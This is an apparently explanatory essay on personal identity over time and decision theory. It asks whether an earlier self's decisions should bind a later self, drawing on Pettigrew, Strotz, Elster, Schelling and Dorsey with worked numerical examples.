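# Whether a past self should bind a present self as strongly as a present self binds a future one

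## The question and its terms

People regularly make decisions that only their later selves can carry out. They resolve to save more, sign instructions that take effect decades later, and begin projects they expect to still be working on in ten years. When the time comes to act, they may want something else. Decision theorists, and philosophers of practical reason more generally (who study how people should decide what to do), ask how much the earlier decision should then count. A related question is whether someone can consistently expect their later self to carry out today's decisions while ignoring what their own earlier self decided or wanted.

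"Earlier self" and "later self" here mean one person considered at two times. Some philosophers think that a person is a series of distinct selves, but using these terms does not require accepting that view.

### Fernando and Blandine

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes two people who face opposite sides of the problem. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities from his retirement on. He has to choose now, and if he accepts he can never reverse the decision. He would like to opt in because he thinks giving to charity is important, but he knows that by the time he retires his values will have changed and he will prefer to give the money to his children.

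For years Blandine wanted to be a musician in a band. She cared above all about the emotional side of life and hoped to explore it through music. She gave up time with her school friends to practise her instruments. She also studied hard, because she doubted that music would earn her a living and wanted other skills to fall back on. Two weeks ago her values changed abruptly, and she no longer cares about the emotional side of life and wants to study particle physics. Some friends now ask her to join their new band, and on the same day a university offers her a place to study physics, which she would not have won without those years of work at school.

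If Fernando may decide the matter for his later self, who will disagree with him, may Blandine ignore her earlier self, who would have disagreed with her?

Many people would answer yes to both halves. Pettigrew takes it to be the common view that Fernando should opt in. On past preferences, he quotes the moral philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disputes Brandt's claim, but it is clearly appealing. Anyone who accepts both answers lets a present self bind a future one but doesn't let a past self bind the present one.

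Fernando is also unusual in wanting to overrule a later preference that he can already predict quite well. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024), describes the normal case of choosing for later. A person deciding in summer whether to book a winter ski holiday tries to guess what their winter preferences will be and wants those preferences to control the choice.

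Readers may sympathize with Fernando partly because his money would go to charity. In the 2020 edition, which Susanne Burri (2022) discusses in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, the older Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri tests the influence of the charities by reversing the case. Her Fernanda would like to spend the 10% on quirky portraits, but knows that at retirement she will prefer to give it to charity. Readers who would let Fernando bind himself but would stop Fernanda are judging what the money is for, rather than whether an earlier self may bind a later one. The version with the children makes this mistake less likely, since both of Fernando's preferences are respectable.

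Blandine's old wish to be a musician may have been conditional on her continuing to want a life in music. If so, the wish would have lapsed when she changed her mind, leaving nothing for her to ignore. Derek Parfit, whom Pettigrew quotes, said that his own youthful desire to be a poet was not conditional on its own persistence, and the question is only interesting if Blandine's wish was like that. The word "may" also needs clarifying, because someone can hold that Blandine is permitted to give her earlier wish some weight without holding that she is required to. The pair of cases casts doubt on the stronger claim that she is free to give it none.

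### Four ways an earlier self can affect a later one

People use the word "bind" for several different things, and the answer for Blandine depends on which of them is meant.

The plainest kind of binding is causal. Luca Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, imagines a philosopher who decides today to spill some ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill today that will give her convulsions tomorrow, so that she knocks over the inkpot, or she could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink. With the pill she makes no choice tomorrow, while with the hired killer she still chooses, but between options whose consequences she changed the day before. Ferrero separates the two cases because only the second leaves her in charge of her own conduct at the time. This report groups them together because both work whether or not she still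 sees any point in spilling ink. Arrangements like the hired killer are commitment devices, which remove a later option or make it less attractive. Ulysses used one when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and Fernando's irrevocable form works in a similar way.

The philosopher could also decide to spill the ink, and tomorrow spill it because she decided to. Here the earlier self affects the later one by giving her a reason. The hardest case is a resolution, an intention formed in advance to withstand an expected change of inclination, with no outside device to enforce it. In a later paper, *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) describes the hold of such decisions as rational authority, as opposed to physical constraint. A person who acts on an earlier decision is in rational control of the action when they perform it.

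It is puzzling how a bare decision could have any authority. Ferrero poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that deciding creates a new reason to act. If the case for spilling ink is as good tomorrow as it is today, and the philosopher can see that it is, she does not need a further reason from her decision. If the case has collapsed overnight, the decision pushes her into something she no longer finds worth doing, as the hired killer was meant to do.

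A promise creates an obligation. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house should turn up even if they have since lost interest in helping, unless the friend releases them. If a person makes a promise to themselves, they can also release themselves from it, so the promise seems worthless. Ferrero traces this worry to Kant. Fernando's case doesn't avoid it because, as Pettigrew points out, the case involves no second party and no promise.

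Finally, an old wish can serve as evidence. Ferrero reports the suggestion that a record of an earlier decision is evidence that one would decide the same way again after thinking it through. Blandine might similarly reason that, since she loved music for years and has loved physics for only a fortnight, her new enthusiasm may pass. Even Brandt could accept this, because on Pettigrew's reading his rule stops past wants from counting in their own right but still allows them as evidence of what a person will value later. This hold on the present self is weak, however, because if Blandine became certain that physics would suit her for life, her old wish would give her no further evidence about that.

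These are easy to confuse. *What We Owe the Past*, an online essay by a writer called Austin, argues that people have ethical obligations to their past selves. One reader replied that past selves are "informative, not normative", accepting that they provide evidence but denying that people have obligations to them.

### Why the question concerns commitments one can break

A lock holds regardless of what the later self thinks of it. If Fernando signs the form, his older self will have no decision to make about the 10%, and so cannot treat his younger self well or badly. Fernando could sign and still consistently tell Blandine to forget about the band, because she never signed anything and his rule would be that signed forms are binding but wishes are not.

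The difficulty arises if the scheme lets members withdraw whenever they like and Fernando simply resolves to give the 10%. He is then relying on his older self to make a gift he will no longer want to make and could cancel with a telephone call. Ferrero recalls Sartre's gambler, who has sworn off gambling but, given another chance to play, realises that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from sitting down at the table. If he can withdraw, Fernando should expect to end up in much the same position.

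In his essay, Austin describes being confirmed in the Catholic Church at 17, which he took to commit him to an hour of mass every Sunday for life. At 27 he says his relationship with the Church is more complicated, but he still aims to go every week and does so 95–98% of the time. He goes partly because he thinks mass is good for him, and partly because he wants himself at 37 to take seriously the commitments he has now, including a pledge to give to charity. He is relying on a principle of temporal symmetry, which says that I should give my earlier self's decisions the same weight I expect my later self to give my present ones.

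The word "expect" in that principle can mean two things. Fernando might just predict that he will stick to his resolution, out of habit or because cancelling is a nuisance. That prediction commits him to no view about his own past. Or he might think that his older self *ought* to stick to it, and would be wrong, or at least irrational, to drop it merely because he now preferred his children. He is making a claim on a later self only if he means the second, so it is fair to ask whether he honours the same kind of claim from earlier selves only in that case.

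### Utility and expected utility

Much of the literature on these cases uses the vocabulary of expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice. A person's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much they value it, all things considered. Utility differs from pleasure and money, so a donation that leaves Fernando poorer can still have high utility for him.

Since people rarely know what will follow from a choice, they also need to consider how likely each outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to how probable the person thinks it would be if they took that option. In symbols, for an option *a* and the possible states of the world *s*:

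V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × U(*a* and *s*)

Here P is the person's degree of confidence, U is their utility, and Σ means to add up the results for every state. On this theory, a rational person picks an option whose V is at least as high as any other's.

Pettigrew illustrates the idea with a learner driver who is deciding whether to practise before a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that she assigns a utility of 8 to practising and passing, 1 to practising and failing, 9 to passing without practice and 2 to failing without it. She thinks she has an 80% chance of passing if she practises and a 40% chance if she does not. Practising then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and not practising has an expected utility of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8. She should therefore practise, even though passing without practice is the best outcome.

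The calculation needs one set of utilities, but Fernando has one set now and will have another when he retires, and the formula does not specify which to use. As Burri notes, such changes are often predictable. For example, a job with a lot of travel may look like good luck at 20 and a burden at 40.

Comparing the strength of preferences at different times is also technically difficult, because utility scales, like temperature scales, have arbitrary units and an arbitrary zero. If someone doubles all their utilities and adds one, the new numbers describe the same preferences, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings can describe the same temperature. This doesn't matter when there is only one set of utilities. But to compare how much Fernando cares about charity now with how much he will care about his children's inheritance later, we need to put both sets on a common scale, and the utilities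 themselves don't provide one.

### What "as strongly" can mean

The claim that a past self binds the present self *as strongly* as the present self binds a future one has at least three readings, which give different results.

**Equal weight for preferences.** On this reading, a preference counts for the same amount whichever self has it. Fernando's case shows how this works if we assume that the problem of the common scale has been solved and consider only two stages of his life, today and retirement. Today he gives opting in a 9 and opting out a 4. At retirement he will give opting in a 5 and opting out an 8. With equal weights, opting in wins by 14 to 12 because today's preference is stronger, not because it came first. If the older Fernando cared more about his children and gave opting out an 11, the result would flip. Equal weight therefore protects earlier selves less than it sounds,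 and a person who accepts it may still have to disappoint them regularly. (Pettigrew also adds up the utilities of different selves, but he allows the weights to differ.) Equal weight also doesn't depend on decisions, so Blandine's old love of music would count even if she had never resolved to do anything about it.

**Equal authority to settle what is done.** A past self's wishes can have weight without having authority. A committee chair may give every member's opinion the same weight as her own and still be the only person who decides. Similarly, Blandine could take her old wishes fully into account and still regard the choice as hers to make now. Equal authority would go further, allowing a decision of her earlier self to settle what she does today, as Fernando hopes his decision will settle what he does at retirement. Such authority must have limits. If every self could settle everything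 for all later selves, the earliest decision on any matter would stand for good, and Fernando could choose the charities only if no younger Fernando had already decided otherwise. Those who defend equal authority therefore need to explain where it stops.

On one reading, the question asks only that people apply the same rule to their past and future selves, whatever that rule is. A reader of a draft of *What We Owe the Past* proposed that all of a person's selves could be parties to a general promise that commitments made at one time "will be honored, to a point", at later times. Each self would gain some influence over the future in return for granting the past the same influence. But the rule "always act on what you want at the time" also applies equally at every date. Blandine can follow it and study physics with a clear conscience, provided that she doesn't object to a later Blandine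 leaving the laboratory to join a band. Applying a single rule does forbid her from dropping her old resolutions at will while thinking her later self would be wrong to do the same.

A single rule can also have very different results for particular selves. Suppose the rule is to honour old commitments when they take no more than an hour or so a week. Austin would have to go to mass on Sunday, but Blandine would be free to turn down the band.

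## Binding a later self: Ulysses and commitment devices

Most of the writing on how people bind their later selves is about commitment devices, and it usually starts from a story in Homer's *Odyssey*. Before Ulysses leaves the goddess Circe's island, she warns him about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and still get home, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He tells them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, they tighten the ropes and row on.

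The rope stops Ulysses from reaching the Sirens. His order to the crew is stranger, because it requires them to obey one of his commands and ignore a later one on the same subject. Economists began by studying constraints like the rope.

### A preference that reverses as the date approaches

The economist Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* with Ulysses' order. He imagined a person who makes the best plan they can for consuming a fixed stock of goods over time, and asked whether they would keep to it if nothing unexpected happened.

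A person may give a future pleasure more or less weight for two reasons. Strotz's example is drinking champagne next September 26. He may care about that date because it is his birthday, or care less about it because it is a long way off. The birthday matters just as much when September arrives, but the distance shrinks every day. In symbols, the value at time τ of a consumption plan *C* is

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(*t* − τ) × *u*(*C*(*t*), *t*) d*t*

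Here *u* is the utility of what the person consumes at date *t*, and it can also depend on the date itself. The weight λ depends only on how far *t* is from the present, and the integral adds up the weighted utilities over the whole period. As time passes, the person weights every date again from the new present.

Strotz proved that people can be sure of keeping to their earlier plans only if λ, the weight they give a reward at a given delay, shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of delay. Someone who cares 10% less about a reward for every extra day of waiting will always value a reward on day 11 at 90% of the same reward on day 10, whether those days are a year away or about to begin. If λ shrinks in any other way, the relative weight of two dates changes as they get closer, and the best plan can change too.

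He did not specify a shape for the discount curve, although he suspected that most people are born overvaluing whatever is near. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, describes the version that most behavioural economists now use. In this version, which comes from the economist David Laibson, a reward's value jumps when it becomes available immediately. In the simplest case, every delayed reward counts for half its size, however long the delay.

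Suppose that someone who values rewards in this way can have either 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 11.

| | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Value on day 10 | 60 | 50 |

On day 0 they prefer the 100, and on day 10 they prefer the 60. They learn nothing in between, and on day 0 they could have predicted the reversal exactly.

On day 0, it therefore makes sense for the planner to pay up to 20 for a device that secures the 100, since 50 minus 20 leaves the 30 they can expect without it. If they could pay later, they would agree to as much as 40, because a delayed fee also counts for half. By day 10, however, they would pay up to 10 to escape the device. A penalty for taking the 60 will work only if it is more than 10 when paid immediately, or more than 20 when paid on day 11.

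Strotz thought that people use commitment devices all the time. They join Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest, and he himself chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought joining the army was perhaps the supreme device open to most people, unless it was marriage. Economists have since run field trials of locked savings accounts and other devices.

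### Three planners

To see what difference foresight makes, suppose that on day 0 someone offers the planner 35 in cash to give up the choice altogether.

A planner who does not foresee the reversal turns the offer down because they think the choice is worth 50. On day 10 they take the 60, which was worth only 30 to them on day 0, so they would have done better to accept the cash. Strotz calls this person a spendthrift.

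Someone with more insight knows they will take the 60 and accepts the 35. Strotz calls this consistent planning, in which the person rejects any plan they will not carry out and picks the best of the rest. If a device costing 5 is available, the planner can do better by buying it, which leaves them with 45. Strotz says that people who are certain about the future always prefer a device to consistent planning. He thinks people use devices less often than this suggests because they are unsure what they will want later and what opportunities they will have, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

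This ranking uses day 0 values. On day 10, the spendthrift has 60, while the person with the device has a claim that they now value at 50 and would happily swap for the 60. Saying that the device left its owner better off therefore means judging the outcome by the earlier self's values.

Strotz thought the later self had no duty to cooperate. He wrote that it is irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was. A man may throw out yesterday's plan because today he is "a different person with a new discount function". Strotz then adds that it is also rational for the man to make sure that tomorrow he does what he wants today.

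Many people give these two answers about Fernando and Blandine, and Strotz's planner can consistently give both, because he expects every later self to ignore him if it can. Strotz never says that the self of day 10 ought to wait for the 100. If that self finds a way to pick the lock, Strotz's theory gives it no reason to hold back. The theory explains why people use locks, but not why someone should keep a resolution without one.

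### Whether a decision can bind without a device

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the emblem of self-binding in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), deals with the cases in which having fewer options is better, though people normally want more. Elster defined self-binding as acting at one time to reduce the options one will have later.

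Elster added several conditions, which the philosopher Rothwell (2025) illustrates with two smokers in *Ulysses Rebound*. One binds himself by refusing to buy another packet so that he will have nothing to smoke. The other leaves her cigarettes at home by accident, so she will not smoke either, but she has not bound herself because she did not do it for that purpose. Elster also required the person to set something in motion in the outside world. He excluded what he called "decisions to decide", since a smoker who has often resolved to stop and failed should expect to fail again.

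The definition is a little too narrow. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek points out in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) that someone might go to an evening lecture to stay away from a bar. They lose the option of drinking with their friends but gain others, so their later options aren't simply fewer. A forfeit doesn't fit the definition well either, because the planner can still take the 60 and pay the penalty.

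Elster had a deeper reason for insisting on an outside device. As Verbeek explains, Elster held that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if they choose it when they can have either. On this view nobody can choose against their present preference, so a planner who takes the 100 on day 10 must prefer it then. A planner who foresees the reversal and wants the 100 must make the 60 unavailable in advance.

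Ainslie describes a way to resist temptation that Elster could accept, since it does not require anyone to act against a present preference. Suppose the same pair of rewards will be offered again later. If the planner must choose for both occasions at once on day 10, the smaller rewards are worth 60 + 30 = 90 and the larger ones 50 + 50 = 100, so the planner now prefers to wait. Ainslie reports an experiment by the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, who offered students five such choices, several days apart. Far more students took the larger, later sums of money when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they expected to make each one separately. The same happened with slices of pizza.

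Outside a laboratory, nothing forces the planner to choose for both occasions together. They could take the 60 today and promise themselves to wait next time, which is worth 60 + 50 = 110 and beats both of the other plans. They will wait today only if they believe that giving in now means giving in next time too. (Ainslie also thinks that Laibson's formula predicts this effect too weakly for people who discount steeply, and he prefers a curve without the sudden jump.) Even when the method works, the planner waits for the sake of the rewards still to come, and the resolution made on day 0 gives them no reason to wait.

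Verbeek rejects Elster's starting point. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he distinguishes preferring something from choosing it and treats a preference as a judgment about which option is better. In his version of the story, Ulysses works in an office in Troy and passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home. He would rather go home to Penelope and dinner, but he knows he will prefer to join his friends when they call to him. He decides in advance to wave and walk on. Verbeek thinks this decision can make it rational for Ulysses to go home even though, when his friends call, he judges the bar to be the better option.

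His argument depends on why people make plans. Their time and powers of reasoning are limited, so they settle some questions early, when they can think clearly. Plans would be useless if people reopened them whenever they felt like it, so a plan should stand until they learn something new. Ulysses learns nothing new outside the bar, because he already knew that his preference would change. He also has reason to distrust a judgment made in a hurry with his friends shouting at him.

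The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro suggested that deciding makes the other option disappear, so that someone who has truly decided to go home can no longer enter the bar. Verbeek disagrees, arguing that this would be a miracle cure for weakness of will. We could also never criticise anyone for breaking a resolution, since a person who went into the bar could never really have decided to go home.

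Verbeek's reply is more modest than it first looks, because it gives an earlier decision authority only when the earlier self was better placed to judge. His example is Mark, an 11-year-old who thinks girls are disgusting but has noticed that slightly older boys change their minds. Verbeek says Mark should not resolve to avoid girls for life, because what is good for a boy of 11 may not be good for one of 16, and Mark has no reason to think he will judge badly at 16. Verbeek takes this idea of authority from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares it to the authority of a doctor, whose orders a patient sensibly follows until they have good reason to think they know better.

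It is hard to say whether the planner on day 10 is more like Ulysses or more like Mark. If it is a mistake to count the 100 at half its size because it comes a day later, Verbeek can tell the planner to stick to the decision of day 0. If the planner simply does care that much about having something now, there is no mistake to guard against. Strotz's figures are the same in either case. (Defenders of resolute choice would hold the planner to the plan without finding any error.)

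Verbeek thinks that some decisions create reasons that have nothing to do with better judgment. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. It lands tails. Fairness now gives her a strong reason to choose Jane that she would not have had without her earlier decision. This seems right, but ignoring the coin would be unfair to the children, so the example doesn't show that she owes anything to the self who made the rule.

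### Which self deserves an ally

Ulysses needed others to tie him to the mast. Many commitment devices also depend on someone else to operate them, who may later receive conflicting requests from the person being bound.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, opens with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them to stop. They ignore him, and hardly anyone in the audience thinks that they did wrong. Schelling asks how an ally should decide which side to take when somebody wants help now in frustrating their own later wishes. (Psychiatric Ulysses contracts, in which patients ask in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse, raise the same question.)

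In ordinary cases, people usually side with the earlier self. If a guest makes his friends promise to stop him from drinking too much and insulting his employer, they feel they owe something to the sober man and little to the drunk who releases them from the promise. Schelling notes that they will also have to explain themselves to the sober man the next day.

The guest is sober again in the morning, just as Ulysses regains his judgment once the ship has passed the Sirens. By helping the earlier self, the friends also help the self who will be there for most of the time afterwards. Fernando's case is different because he will not go back to being the young man who wanted to give to charity, so no later self will be glad that he was held to it.

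Even the easy cases troubled Schelling. He observed that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". He first thought that Ahab's case was simple because, in Ahab's place, he would thank the crew afterwards. He then imagined thanking them and learning that his other leg needed the same treatment. He might want to take back his thanks, in case the crew took it as permission to begin again. A person who is no longer in pain, or not yet in pain, is a poor judge of how much the pain should count. Schelling concluded that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, and that he was just taking sides when he favoured the Ahab who wanted to live.

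Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that, of a person's two conflicting selves, the authentic one plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. This fits Ulysses, since the Ulysses who hears the song makes no plans to tie up the one who doesn't. But Schelling warned that the wrong self might bind the other first. If the law enforced promises to oneself, Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Both selves might also be authentic, as with a patient who pleads for death every night and is glad every midday that nobody complied. Looking for the authentic self would not help that patient's doctors, who would still have to decide how to treat two sincere requests fairly.

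American law mostly stays out of these disputes, according to Schelling. A person can't sign into a weight-loss camp and legally require the managers to keep them there when they ask to leave. They can bind themselves by enlisting in the army, but only because the army has its own interest in enforcing the contract. Schelling thought the law might cautiously experiment with enforceable vows, though he worried about people whose circumstances changed. Someone who had sworn off cigarettes under a large penalty might learn that they were dying of something unrelated to smoking and want to smoke again.

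Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, has recently considered the problem from the crew's point of view. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from his November 2025 lecture and sharing its title with Elster's book, he says he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Ulysses's crew can't simply obey whichever order he gave first. Suppose he had heard the song before anyone warned him, and had ordered the crew to leave him on the Sirens' island and ignore any later pleas to take him home. Even though that order came first, the crew should still have dragged him back to the ship once the singing stopped. In Homer's story, they are right to obey the earlier Ulysses because Circe has told him what the Sirens do to people, and because the man tied to the mast is under a spell.

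Strotz also trusted earlier selves when they were too far from a choice to be tempted by it, not simply because they came earlier. He would let people tie up their future spending if the arrangement did not start for a couple of years. Mr Smith in 1955 could compare his needs in 1960 and 1970 as well as anyone, because neither date was close enough to tempt him. Likewise, the planner on day 0 halves both rewards and so treats the two days alike. But Strotz was wary of arrangements that bring a pleasure now and leave a later self to pay for it. Someone who takes out a loan for a spending spree binds their later self very effectively, but the earlier self is the one who has given in to temptation.

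### Constitutions and binding other people

Writers have often compared constitutions to the ropes around Ulysses. Elster quotes an early example from Spinoza, who noted that Persian kings could not repeal laws once established. Rothwell cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described a constitution as Peter sober binding Peter drunk. In 1979 Elster suggested that regular elections might be a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness.

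By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster thought this had been a mistake. He doubted whether constitutions could bind a society at all, since nobody outside it can enforce the limits, apart perhaps from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. He also objected that constitutions may bind people other than those who write them, as the American constitution limited citizens who had not yet been born. The legal scholar Holmes (1988) takes up the same difficulty in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asking how government by consent can be reconciled with a constitutional convention that pre-empts the consent of later generations.

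If later selves resemble other people, Fernando has a similar problem. Strotz accepted the comparison and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He likened them to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the proceeds, then dies, and the next eldest takes over. If one of them uses his year in charge to set up an irrevocable trust favouring the brothers he likes best, he is overruling his successors, and nobody would call that self-control.

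On this view, Fernando needs a reason for signing the form that would justify deciding for someone else, so he can't defend it by saying that the pension is his own. Saving a person from death might be such a reason, which would cover Ulysses and Ahab, but preferring charities to that person's children probably would not be.

Rothwell reports that Elster, in his first book, noticed that each generation wants to be free to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. Elster concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound, but also no legitimate right to bind those who follow. If the same applies to selves, Blandine may turn down the band and Fernando has no right to sign. Strotz could agree that Fernando has no such right and add that a commitment device works without one.

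Some kinds of binding are easier to defend, even between strangers, because they also make things possible. Holmes compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict what people can say but also allow them to say anything at all. Much of what earlier selves do is like this. Blandine's years of schoolwork used up time she can't get back but left her with more options, whereas Fernando's form only takes options away.

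Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too quickly. In her view, people can have commitments they never chose, so a constitution can commit the present generation even though others wrote it. If she is right, Blandine couldn't escape an old decision merely by saying a different self made it. But Rothwell allows that it may still be unfair for one generation to bind the next, and Blandine could make the same complaint about her earlier self.

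Elster still believed that individuals can bind themselves. He argued that a person has one part that is in charge and can plan for the long term, and that this part may restrain the impulsive ones, whereas no group of citizens has a comparable claim to speak for everyone else in a society. This fits a smoker or Ulysses at the mast, but not Fernando, who at retirement will plan for his children as calmly and carefully as he now plans for the charities.

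## The argument that past selves have an equal claim

Strotz's planner restricts his later selves' choices because he expects no help from them. People who take up an instrument or start writing a book usually rely on their later selves to continue willingly, since nobody can force themselves in advance to practise for ten years. Dale Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, argues that people who rely on their later selves in this way should show their earlier selves' projects the same respect they count on from their later selves.

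### Dorsey's argument from cooperation

In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Antti Kauppinen sets out the argument using the example of someone who starts to knit a sweater.

1. Long projects need cooperation across time. The knitter can cast on the first stitches today, but her work will come to nothing unless she also does her part next month.
2. If she is sensible, she therefore starts with a cooperative attitude. She expects her later self to recognise the effort she is making now and to keep going so that the project succeeds.
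3. Her present self is also the later self of her past. By expecting next month's self to respect today's work, she accepts that an earlier self's work can have a claim on a later one.
4. If she then gives little or no weight to the projects of her own earlier selves, she treats like cases differently. Dorsey calls this combination of attitudes "normatively unsavory". It is like expecting someone to return a favour to me while I refuse to return the same favour to someone else.

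Strotz's planner would reject the claim about the cooperative attitude. He never thinks that a later self would be wrong to stop, so he can abandon his old projects without inconsistency. But unless he can set up a suitable penalty for quitting, he has to avoid every project he expects to tire of halfway through, including many books and most doctorates.

The argument applies to people who make demands on their later selves, but it only requires them to meet the same demands from their earlier selves. The knitter might expect her later self to finish the sweater no matter what, or to finish it unless she finds something much better to do. In the second case, she may also drop an old project when something much better comes along. If Blandine would think it wrong for her later self to abandon years of physics for a two-week-old enthusiasm, she should hesitate before turning down the band.

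The last step is the most doubtful. Dorsey used the same kind of argument again in a later book. Reviewing that book in *Dale Dorsey, A Theory of Prudence*, Christopher Frugé suspects that the argument begs the question. People who think it is rational to favour the present and future can reply that there is nothing unsavoury about the knitter's attitudes, because her bias justifies them. But by next month, today's knitting will also be in the past, and if the bias is rational then as well, her later self will be right to ignore it. She can still want her later self to finish the sweater, as Strotz's planner would, but she can no longer say that her later self ought to.

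Kauppinen objects instead that Dorsey treats the selves as separate when he describes their cooperation but as one person when he describes what someone owes to herself.

### Projects and other goods

In *Prudence and past selves* (2018), Dorsey defends neutrality between past and future about the success or failure of long-term projects, but says that a bias towards the present and future is defensible for some other goods. Pain is the usual example of something people treat differently once it is over. Kauppinen recalls Parfit's observation that we would rather have been to the dentist yesterday than have to go tomorrow, and counts Dorsey among the defenders of this preference.

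Projects might be special because the success of yesterday's knitting may still be undecided, while nobody can make yesterday's toothache hurt less. According to Frugé, Dorsey holds that a successful project benefits a person at the times when they valued it, even if those times are past. On this view, if Blandine joined the band and it went well, her life would have gone better for her at 15, when she was practising for it.

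The restriction to projects leaves out many old wishes. Pettigrew quotes the philosopher Richard Hare, who imagines having wanted as a small boy to drive trains. At 18, when he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, someone offers him a job as an engine driver. If the boy never acted on his ambition, he put in no effort for the 18-year-old to respect. According to Kauppinen, Dorsey counts the satisfaction of past attitudes as a benefit to a past self, so Dorsey might still say that taking the job would benefit the boy. But the argument from cooperation would give Hare no reason to take it.

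The argument helps Fernando less than he might hope, for the same reason. A preference about how to spend part of a pension in thirty years is not yet a project. His case would be stronger if he had spent those years building up a charity that needed the money.

Blandine did put in the work, and Dorsey has discussed people in a similar position. In his example, as Frugé describes it, someone values a project for a long time and then suddenly comes to prefer another that is incompatible with it. Dorsey thinks pursuing the older project would be more valuable for this person, even though they now value it less, and concludes that a project can be worth more to someone than the strength of their attachment suggests. Frugé agrees that the older project would be more valuable, but he thinks this is because the person still values it more, having valued it for longer and invested more in it. If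 he is right, Blandine may still care about music more than she believes.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew gives past selves a say without assuming that anyone makes demands on the future. He treats a person as a kind of committee whose members are her selves at different times, each with its own utilities. When she makes a choice, she takes a weighted average of them. With *n* selves, the value of an option *a* is

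V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × [*w*₁U₁(*s*) + *w*₂U₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*s*)]

This is the formula for expected utility, except that a weighted average of all the selves' utilities replaces the single utility U. The weights *w* add up to 1 and set how much each self counts. (Pettigrew also lets the weights vary from one possible state of the world to another.) *Rationality and Success* (Preston Greene, 2013) describes standard decision theory as privileging the perspective of the time of decision, which in this formula would mean giving the present self a weight of 1. On Brandt's view, past wants don't count in their own right, so every past self gets a weight of 0.

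To see how much weight Blandine's past would need, suppose that her past selves value a life in music at 10 and a life in physics at 1. Her present and future selves value music at 2 and physics at 8. These numbers are invented, and they assume a common scale. If her past selves have a total weight of *w*, the two options score

music: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*

physics: 1*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 7*w*

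Music wins only if 2 + 8*w* is greater than 8 − 7*w*, which means that *w* must be more than 0.4.

| Total weight of past selves | Music | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

Blandine can therefore give her past a fifth of the total weight and still favor physics by a comfortable margin. The threshold depends on how much she now prefers physics. If her present and future selves valued it at only 3, giving her past a weight of just over 0.1 would be enough to favor music.

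Giving every self the same weight might seem fairest, but it would let a young person change course and hold an older one to a life she no longer wants. Suppose that Blandine has 70 selves, one for each year of her life from the age of 10 to the age of 80. If she is 18 now, her 8 past selves have a combined weight of about 0.11, so she should study physics. If her values had instead changed at 50, after 40 years devoted to music, her past selves would have a combined weight of about 0.57, and she would have to stay in the band. On these numbers, the turning point comes at 38.

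Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights. He argues that such a requirement would alienate some people from the decisions their present selves make, and Blandine at 50 looks like one of them. He doesn't say she would be irrational to accept this alienation. In his view, rationality leaves people largely free to set their own weights, and the few limits on this freedom are closer to moral requirements.

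He suggests that people should give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to. Two selves may be connected because they share memories, beliefs or values, or because one benefits from a sacrifice the other made. Blandine's case is awkward because she no longer shares her earlier self's most important values, but she got her place at university through that self's hard work.

### Roshni and her grandmother

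To show what follows from such sacrifices, Pettigrew starts with a case involving two people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school. Later she set aside her painting and her walks in the countryside to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Her grandmother, who has just died, never said that she wanted Roshni to go to university, but Roshni knows that she did. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but her grandmother's wish tips the balance towards it.

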